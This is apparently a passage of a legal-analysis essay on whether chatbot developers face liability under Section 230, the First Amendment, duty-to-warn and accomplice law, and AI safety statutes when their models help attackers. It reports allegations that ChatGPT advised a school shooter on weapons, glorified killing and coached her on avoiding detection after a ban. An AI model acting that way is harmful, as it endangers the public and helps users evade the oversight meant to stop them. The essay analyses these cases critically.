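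## Do free speech law and Section 230 protect the developer?

The toxin victims could lose in an American court even if their negligence or product claim is sound, because the developer has two further defences. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech. It applies to private lawsuits too, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for speech.

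### Is the answer someone else's content?

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, for example, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta. A company that helps to create or develop content counts as a provider of that content, so Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for it. The law also does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

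Because of the word "another", Section 230 protects the developer only if it can show that someone else provided the chatbot's answers. In the toxin case, the attacker typed the questions, but the developer's model wrote the answers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that Section 230 would not apply to AI-generated text. He was speaking during the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". But he only assumed for the sake of discussion that his point was right, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

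Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that protection should depend on how a system produces its text. Their analysis implies roughly the following:

| How the chatbot produced the answer | Likely protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| Quoted a published page word for word | Strong, as for a search engine |
| Found several pages and combined them in new words | Uncertain |
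| Reworked text that the user had supplied | Some for the user's text, little for additions |
| Composed new text from patterns learned in training | Weak |

The best argument for protecting an answer assembled from other people's text compares chatbots to search engines. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the short extracts Google shows under its search results, because they came entirely from other people's pages. The commentator Jess Miers argues that the law should protect ChatGPT too, since its answers also derive from what other people wrote. Fortune (2025) describes a related argument that a chatbot might qualify if it neutrally processes whatever people type, because courts have protected "content neutral" algorithms, which organise users' material without altering it.

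However, an answer combined from several sources can contain claims that appear in none of them. Even an exact quotation may lose protection if the chatbot changes its meaning. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and replied with a medical website's list of things not to do.

The answers that help a weapon-maker most are also likely to be the least protected. A chatbot that works out why one person's experiment failed has written something that no web page contains, so Section 230 is less likely to protect its developer. If the chatbot only repeated a published paper, the developer would have a decent Section 230 defence but might not need it, because the victims would struggle to prove that the chatbot made any difference.

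Training a model to be safer may also weaken the defence. Developers pay people to write and rate example answers, and training on these makes the output safer but makes it look more like the company's own work. Henderson and colleagues worry that a developer could keep more legal protection by skipping this training.

A website that hosts someone else's open-weight model probably has Section 230 protection, but the company that created the model may not. If the attacker runs the model entirely on his own computer, the model may not count as an online service.

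### What judges have decided about Section 230

No court appears to have ruled that Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 survey by the law firm Crowell, still treats the law's application to generative AI as an open question.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes the closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors who had fallen for a stock fraud sued Meta, alleging that its AI tools had written part of the fraudulent advertisements. Meta invoked Section 230, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but said the "language is still the creation of Meta." On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit that complained only about Meta's algorithms spreading the scammers' advertisements.

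A chatbot developer looks even more like an author than Meta did, because someone who asks a technical question supplies none of the answer, while the scammers supplied the message they wanted to promote. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and in June he dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law barred the claims.

Many claimants avoid the problem by suing over a system's design instead of its content. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, finds that the first chatbot cases have mostly done this. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the approach also worked against Meta in April 2026, when the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue over features that allegedly make Instagram addictive. The court reasoned that the alleged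 harm came from the platform's design.

The toxin victims could likewise blame the classifier. The developer would reply that a classifier only decides which text users see, so the complaint is really about content. That reply would be strong if other users had written the text, since Section 230 generally protects decisions about whether to remove their posts, but it is much weaker when the company's own model wrote it.

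A developer that loses its Section 230 defence early in a case may have to wait a long time to appeal. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hear early appeals by Meta and TikTok. It held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports. A developer in those states could have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence. The Massachusetts court allowed an early appeal, so the timing depends partly on where the victims sue.

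### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

The First Amendment protects a good deal of dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case about the mushroom encyclopedia, the readers also accused the publisher of negligence, but the judges refused to create a duty to check a book's accuracy, partly to protect free expression. Henderson and colleagues say that courts generally require more than carelessness before holding someone liable for speech that led to a death. This is a serious problem for the toxin victims, whose main claim is negligence.

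The developer could add that its answers were accurate, whereas the encyclopedia was wrong about a deadly mushroom. But the encyclopedia's readers had chosen to rely on it, while the 200 people at the public event had never seen the chatbot's answers. The developer's model also wrote every answer, whereas the publisher had not written the encyclopedia.

Careless speech can also lead to liability for someone else's crime. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), California's highest court ruled in favour of a student whom a school administrator had sexually assaulted. The administrator's former employers had helped him get the job by giving him falsely positive references. Like the student, the toxin victims were strangers to the speaker, but they would be suing over true information, which is harder to penalise.

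*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best precedent for victims who sue over published instructions. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing, and a man used it to murder three people. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that the First Amendment would not protect Paladin if it had published the book with the "specific purpose of assisting and encouraging" such crimes. The court described the instructions as so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present with the would-be murderer". This description fits a chatbot better than a book, because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to one person.

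However, the ruling depended on Paladin's unusual concession, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Paladin claimed that the Constitution protected it anyway. The court expected to see such evidence of intent "in only the rarest case". A chatbot developer would deny that intent, and could point to its usage rules, refusal training and classifiers as evidence that it had tried to prevent the crime.

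The developer's own warnings, such as a system card that describes the risk of misuse, may help to prove that an attack was foreseeable, but they would not show that the developer wanted to assist it. Henderson and colleagues think that even general knowledge that a model gives criminals dangerous advice would probably not be enough. They suggest the case could be stronger if a company's staff had trained a model to help with every request, including criminal ones. *Rice* would also be more useful against someone who had deliberately retrained an open-weight model to give advice on weapons.

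### Why the incitement test fits instructions poorly

The developer would prefer the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under this test, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if:

- the speaker intends to bring about lawless action;
- that action is imminent; and
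- the speech is likely to produce it.

A technical answer would almost never meet this test, because it explains how to do something without urging anyone to do it. The attacker in the toxin case also spent several weeks asking questions before he acted. A court that applied the test literally could punish an angry speech to a mob but not an accurate weapon recipe, even if the recipe was far more dangerous.

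The *Rice* court avoided this result by distinguishing abstract advocacy from detailed help with a crime. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), however, a federal appeals court refused to hold the magazine liable after a teenager died copying a dangerous practice described in an article. Henderson and colleagues note that most courts have rejected liability when the facts were less extreme than in *Rice*, and that scholars have criticised the reasoning in *Rice*.

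*United States v. Freeman* (1985) suggests where the boundary might lie. Freeman had encouraged people to resist paying tax. The appeals court held that the incitement test applied to his general advice but not to his help in preparing particular false tax returns. A chatbot's general explanation of how a toxin works resembles Freeman's general advice, while weeks of help with one man's failed attempts looks more like preparing a particular return. But Freeman knew whom he was helping and why, whereas the developer might not have known about the man's conversations.

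Automated screening complicates a developer's claim of ignorance. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no employee had looked at the fraudulent advertisements because software had reviewed them. The judge would not let Meta claim ignorance on that basis. If other courts agree, blocked requests might count as evidence of what a developer knew, but they would not show that it intended to help.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech at all?

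All these precedents concern human speakers or publishers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about a teenager's suicide, the company compared its app to video games and other media that courts already protect. Judge Conway thought it had not explained why the comparison held or shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should count as speech, Courthouse News reports. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point again.

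The judge allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so her ruling was less unfavourable to the defence than some headlines implied. The free speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged her to let an appeals court decide the matter immediately. She refused that July, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), and the case later settled. No appeals court seems to have answered the question since. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting is now contesting the same defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

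The ruling has attracted strong criticism. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also considers AI output speech, and warns against letting the government decide what a chatbot may answer. They are probably right that the output deserves some protection. A clear explanation of a disease is just as useful to a patient if software wrote it, and a government that could freely censor chatbots would control much of what people read. But the law doesn't protect all speech, including fraud and threats, so a particular chatbot answer may still be unprotected.

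### Whose speech would it be?

The developer has the strongest claim to be the speaker, because it trained the model and decided what the model should refuse. Companies have free speech rights, so it would not matter that the chatbot has none. But no employee wrote or approved the toxin answer, and the developer had built a classifier to prevent answers like it, so it would be odd for the developer to defend the answer as something it wanted to say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether an AI system that removes posts is always carrying out a human editorial choice.

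The attacker is a less plausible speaker, since he mostly asked questions. He could claim a right to receive the answers, but few judges would be sympathetic to his interest in learning how to poison someone. The developer would have a stronger argument if it emphasised its other users' right to receive information, since they might lose useful answers if it were liable. This argument depends on the reader's rights, so it can work even if the answer is nobody's speech.

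A developer that defends its chatbot's answers as its own speech may lose the protection of Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to a child, a federal appeals court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so fell outside Section 230. A New York appeals court took the opposite view of recommendation algorithms in 2025. If the *Anderson* reasoning applies to chatbots, a developer can hardly claim an answer as its own speech and also attribute it to "another" provider, as Section 230 requires. Goldman suggests this may be one attraction of relying on users' rights instead, because the company then need not say who is speaking.

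### How strong are the two defences?

Section 230 is probably a weak defence for the toxin answers, because the developer's model wrote them. It would be stronger if the chatbot had only quoted published pages. A court could still adopt Miers's broader view, but *Bouck* weighs against it and no ruling on chatbots supports it.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to victims' claims than Section 230. If the victims argue that the answers themselves were negligent, the developer can rely on *Winter* and the incitement test, and can distinguish *Rice* by denying intent. The developer would have a good chance of defeating the claim if the court accepts that the answers are speech.

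As with the product claim, the victims would have a stronger case if they criticised the safeguards rather than the answers. Goldman thinks this distinction isn't real, because an app's design is part of its expression and nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app says. He cites an Illinois decision that gave several First Amendment reasons for rejecting claims over the allegedly addictive design of the gaming platform Roblox.

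His objection is strongest against safeguards that would block a lot of legitimate speech, such as almost all biology questions, and weaker against a classifier that blocks only detailed help with making toxins. If the attacker had announced that he wanted to poison a crowd, the developer could have refused to help him without denying anyone else an answer. It would struggle to identify any protected speech that refusing would have suppressed.

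## Must a developer warn the police, and can it be an accomplice?

The toxin victims might also sue over what the developer's staff did after seeing the attacker's requests. If a reviewer read his blocked messages, closed his account and told nobody, the victims could argue that the company should have called the police, or that it became his accomplice by letting him carry on. No court appears to have decided either claim in a case about a chatbot and a weapon of mass harm. The closest lawsuits concern shootings at a Canadian school and an American university.

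### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

The two sides broadly agree on what OpenAI did. In June 2025, its software flagged her conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers looked at them. The company banned her account but did not tell the police, and she opened another account. Chief executive Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

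The plaintiffs allege that an internal safety team recommended calling the police and that company leaders vetoed the idea to protect OpenAI's reputation, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports. OpenAI told Canadian officials that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. It denies that Altman was involved or that the company's valuation influenced the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

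The plaintiffs quote the conversations in an amended complaint of 8 December. They allege that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on weapons, told her that killing would make her famous, and coached her on avoiding detection after she mentioned the ban (ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026)). OpenAI says they quote selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says she eventually complained about the newer version's cautious replies and said she would switch to another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

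The refusals show the safeguards often worked, but they don't rebut the allegation about the other replies. They may also help the plaintiffs, who can ask how one user could trigger so many refusals without anyone looking at her second account. The fall in usage helps OpenAI more, because it suggests she had alternatives.

Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more plaintiffs joined in September. British Columbia then filed its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it left mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports.

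OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It would probably also face lower damages there, because Canada's Supreme Court has capped awards for pain and suffering since 1978. It has now asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the claims outright, with a hearing set for 11 February 2027. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not ruled on liability. On 3 December she refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, but allowed the parties to black out specific guidance on making weapons.

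### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. Like the widow who sued earlier, she alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

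OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these cases too. In one motion, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is stronger than it would be in Tumbler Ridge, because no public account seems to show that OpenAI's staff reviewed the gunman's conversations before the attack, so his victims have to argue that the company should have noticed him. No ruling on the motions appears to be public.

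Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, then brought a civil suit against the company and Altman on 1 June, according to The News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). In September he asked a judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adds more safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). That request seems poorly matched to the harm he complains of, since the existing models would keep running. No criminal charge against OpenAI appears to have followed by early December.

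### The therapist and the threatened woman

American law rarely requires anyone to report a stranger's plans. The main exception that plaintiffs invoke comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

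California's highest court held that if a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient, but it protects victims who have no relationship with the therapist. It appeals to people suing OpenAI because ChatGPT's users confide in it, sometimes about violence, and the people they go on to hurt are strangers to the company.

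OpenAI replies that it does not have the "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", which applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Its best argument is that no victim was identifiable. It says that more than 10,000 messages in the Tumbler Ridge case referred to neither the school nor any plaintiff. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same California court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child.

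The plaintiffs can answer that *Thompson* was mostly about how useless it is to warn a whole neighbourhood. A call to the police about one person is much more useful, and they allege that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people. I find this fairly persuasive as an argument that OpenAI should have called the police, but the court would have to go well beyond *Tarasoff* to hold that California law required it to.

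The comparison with a therapist is weak in other ways. A therapist examines the patient and has professional standards for judging danger, whereas a reviewer sees text that may be fiction, a joke or a cry for help. But a developer, unlike a therapist, can search every conversation and block the user. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators included threat assessment professionals, which would make its staff look more like experts.

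Another argument for a duty is that OpenAI took one on. Under the Restatement of Torts, someone who voluntarily starts protecting others can be liable for doing it badly, but usually only if that increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. OpenAI had a review team and a policy on referring cases to the police. But it's hard to see how families in Tumbler Ridge relied on a policy they had probably never heard of, or how banning the account increased the danger.

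The new allegations may matter more than any of this. The plaintiffs don't need a special relationship if OpenAI's own conduct created the risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who caught up with a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station was liable even though it had no special relationship with any of them. If ChatGPT really coached the shooter, her victims can argue that OpenAI's product added to the danger, and they may not need *Tarasoff*.

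Moving the cases to Canada would not necessarily help OpenAI on this point. In *Fullowka v. Pinkerton's of Canada* (2010), Canada's Supreme Court held that a security firm owed a duty of care to nine miners killed by a striking worker's bomb, though it found that the firm had met that duty. OpenAI would argue that, unlike the firm, it had not been hired to provide security. In a 1999 case about a psychiatrist's confidential report, the court also accepted that danger to an identifiable group can justify breaking a confidence. That ruling permits a warning but does not require one. Still, a school's pupils fit that test more easily than one that requires a named victim.

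Even if a developer had a duty to warn, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome. Poddar's therapist called the police, but that didn't save Tarasoff. In Tumbler Ridge, a call in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act, but nobody has yet presented evidence in court on whether they would have found grounds to do so.

The duty in *Tarasoff* requires an identifiable victim, such as the wife of a man who asks how to poison her. Someone trying to start an epidemic threatens everyone rather than anyone in particular, so *Tarasoff*, read literally, gives the least protection against the largest attacks. The hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons would have triggered the duty only if they had also threatened someone identifiable.

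### What would a duty to report cost?

Lawmakers could instead require developers to report dangerous users. The amount of police work this created would depend on the threshold for reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 700 million users and that one in 100,000 of them describes a violent plan each month. That makes 7,000 reports a month. If ten of these people are serious, the police must look into 700 people for each real plot. At two hours a report, the work would take nearly 90 full-time officers.

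If the developer instead reported only users who name a target or a date, it might send 70 reports containing five of the ten real plots. One in 14 reports would then concern a real plot, but the police would not hear about the other five. Any threshold involves a trade-off between false reports and missed plots, though better reviewers can reduce both.

The 6,990 people wrongly reported in the first version would include novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts they would never act on. A global company would also have to decide which police to call, since in some countries reporting a political dissident could do more harm than the dissident would.

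Reporting may also discourage people from asking for help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase. There is some evidence for this: the economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. That is one study of therapists, and I wouldn't assume the same figure applies to chatbots, but it is a good reason to consider the harm that reporting might do.

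The law gives users less privacy than many of them probably expect. In a copyright case, a judge gave less weight to OpenAI's privacy objection because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, as the National Law Review explains. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law for electronic messages, prevented disclosure of the conversations. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act allows the companies it does cover to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to.

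Existing reporting duties are narrower than the one the plaintiffs want. American online services must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That would cover many planned attacks if a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, which is unclear. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, but it doesn't require companies to call the police about a threat to someone else.

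A developer could avoid a duty that depends on what it knows by reviewing fewer conversations. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring some monitoring, but that would further reduce privacy.

For now, users and the public depend mostly on developers' voluntary measures. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had made its referral criteria more flexible. It also promised direct contact with the Canadian authorities and better detection of people who return after a ban. These changes are sensible, but its published test is still whether a risk is "imminent". That test works better for a shooting, which may be hours away, than for a biological weapon, which could take months to prepare. By the time such an attack was imminent, the police might have little chance of preventing it. A persistent and specific effort to make a mass-casualty weapon should be enough for a referral, even without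 a date or a target.

### When does help make someone an accomplice?

Aiding and abetting is a more serious accusation than negligence because the plaintiffs must show that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has recently rejected two such claims against companies with millions of customers.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, explaining that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had given the group the same service as everyone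 else, and the family could not connect that service closely enough to the attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they knew some dealers were illegally selling guns that reached drug cartels. The Court, unanimous again, ruled for the makers. It held that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and that failing to police dealers more strictly was not taking part in the dealers' crimes.

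Two older cases, both of which the Court discussed in *Taamneh*, show where the line falls on the other side.

| Case | What the defendant knew | What help it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) | A small-town doctor was buying far more morphine than patients could need | Kept selling to him in bulk | Conspiracy conviction upheld |
| *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) | Her partner was making money from some kind of property crime | Kept his accounts and handled sales for years | Liable for a killing during a burglary |
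| *Taamneh* | A terrorist group was among its users | The service that everyone received | Claim rejected |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Some dealers broke the law | Ordinary wholesale supply | Claim rejected |

Merely offering a chatbot to the public, much as Twitter offered its platform, is almost certainly not aiding and abetting, even if the developer knows that some users are dangerous. But a chatbot's answers vary more from user to user than a social media service does. If the toxin attacker described a failed experiment and the chatbot diagnosed it, he received help that nobody else did, and that help directly aided the crime. This makes it easier to show substantial help. In *Taamneh*, the Court also left room for liability when a company provides its services in an unusual way or sells unusually dangerous goods, and detailed advice on a weapon might qualify.

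Knowledge is harder to prove, because no employee saw the tailored answer the model produced, and courts have no settled way to treat a program's output as a company's state of mind. American prosecutors have charged a Washington state woman with conspiracy over Tumbler Ridge. They say she talked to Van Rootselaar for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. If they can prove this, they will have shown that she knew whom she was helping and for what purpose. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave similar advice, but they still need to show that someone at OpenAI had that knowledge.

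An internal flag helps the plaintiffs, because once a reviewer has read the conversations, the company can't claim that it only knew about misuse in general. But OpenAI banned the account it had flagged, which suggests that it didn't want to help the user, and the later advice allegedly came through a second account. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they could show that staff had recognised the second account and left it open.

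Suppose a reviewer at the chatbot's developer concludes that the attacker is making a poison and recommends a ban, but the company overrules the reviewer because the attacker is a paying customer. The chatbot then helps him for another month. That begins to resemble *Direct Sales*, where the company kept supplying a buyer whose orders had no plausible innocent explanation. If the reviewer instead mistakes the attacker for a pharmacology student, the developer is at most negligent.

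The two Supreme Court decisions interpreted federal statutes, so they do not bind a state court applying its own tort law. But both drew on general common-law principles, and California's test is no easier for plaintiffs, because it also requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong. I expect negligence to be the stronger of the Tumbler Ridge claims.

### Could prosecutors charge a developer?

Two federal crimes seem, at first sight, to fit a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. Under section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, it is a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, in either of two situations:

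- the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence; or
- the teacher knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020, a US Army soldier named Jarrett Smith pleaded guilty under this law after sending people instructions for explosives online.

Section 175, on biological weapons, punishes anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The law exempts peaceful and protective purposes, including genuine research. Its wording on assistance does not mention lone attackers, but a prosecutor could use the general federal law on aiding and abetting to charge someone who helped one.

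These requirements protect almost every developer. A developer's safeguards are evidence that it did not intend an attack, and it seldom knows what a particular user is planning. Anthropic investigated cases of scientists doing weapons-relevant research and was still not sure of their purpose. The requirements would not protect a developer that published a model specifically to help terrorists, or a person who stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and gave it to someone he knew was planning an attack.

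The second part of section 842(p) could conceivably apply to an ordinary developer, because it requires knowledge rather than a wish to cause harm. If an employee knew that a user was planning an attack and deliberately let the chatbot go on instructing him, a prosecutor could at least argue that the developer had broken this law. The argument would be harder to make if one employee knew about the user's plan and another knew what the chatbot was telling him. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash transactions, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to find a guilty purpose by combining different employees' states of mind.

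A developer that chooses not to look at how customers use its chatbot may still be liable. The Supreme Court treats someone as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer might meet that test if it stopped keeping logs because it suspected a particular customer of making weapons, but it would not meet the test by keeping no logs for hospitals to protect their patients.

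State homicide law may be a bigger risk than either weapons offence, since some of it requires no intent to harm. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which means a reckless disregard for human life, far worse than ordinary carelessness. Companies can be guilty of such crimes. In 2020, the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. PG&E's equipment caused that fire directly, whereas Florida's prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI's recklessness caused deaths that a gunman chose to inflict. They might also have to overcome Section 230, because its exception for federal prosecutions does not cover state ones.

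## What do AI safety statutes require, and what do they punish?

Lawsuits and criminal charges usually come only after an attack. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed statutes that apply to frontier developers before anyone gets hurt. In the two states, a developer breaks the law mainly by failing to publish a safety plan, follow it or make required reports. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risk of harm. None of the three statutes lets victims of an attack sue over a violation.

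### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Publishing an open-weight model counts as deploying it. SB 53 would usually not cover a small model built for biology, however dangerous it was. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may need a further law.

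The duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can contribute, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The toxin attack in the earlier example injured 200 people, so it could qualify if more than 50 of the injuries were serious and the chatbot's help was expert-level.

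The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It gives developers a version of their usual defence, but how far it protects them depends on whether a court considers each fact separately or the assembled plan.

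A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic's 2026 rewording of its CB-2 threshold would need a public justification if it counts as material.

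Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But misuse counts as an incident only once it has caused harm, so this law does not require a report when a reviewer discovers that a user is planning a chemical attack.

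Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that only whistleblowers have a private right to sue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

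New York's original RAISE Act prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's summary, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops this ban, which was the Act's most demanding part, and copies most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

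New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it could, for example, demand more detail about biological testing without a new statute.

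### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates risk management more directly. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2* (2026).

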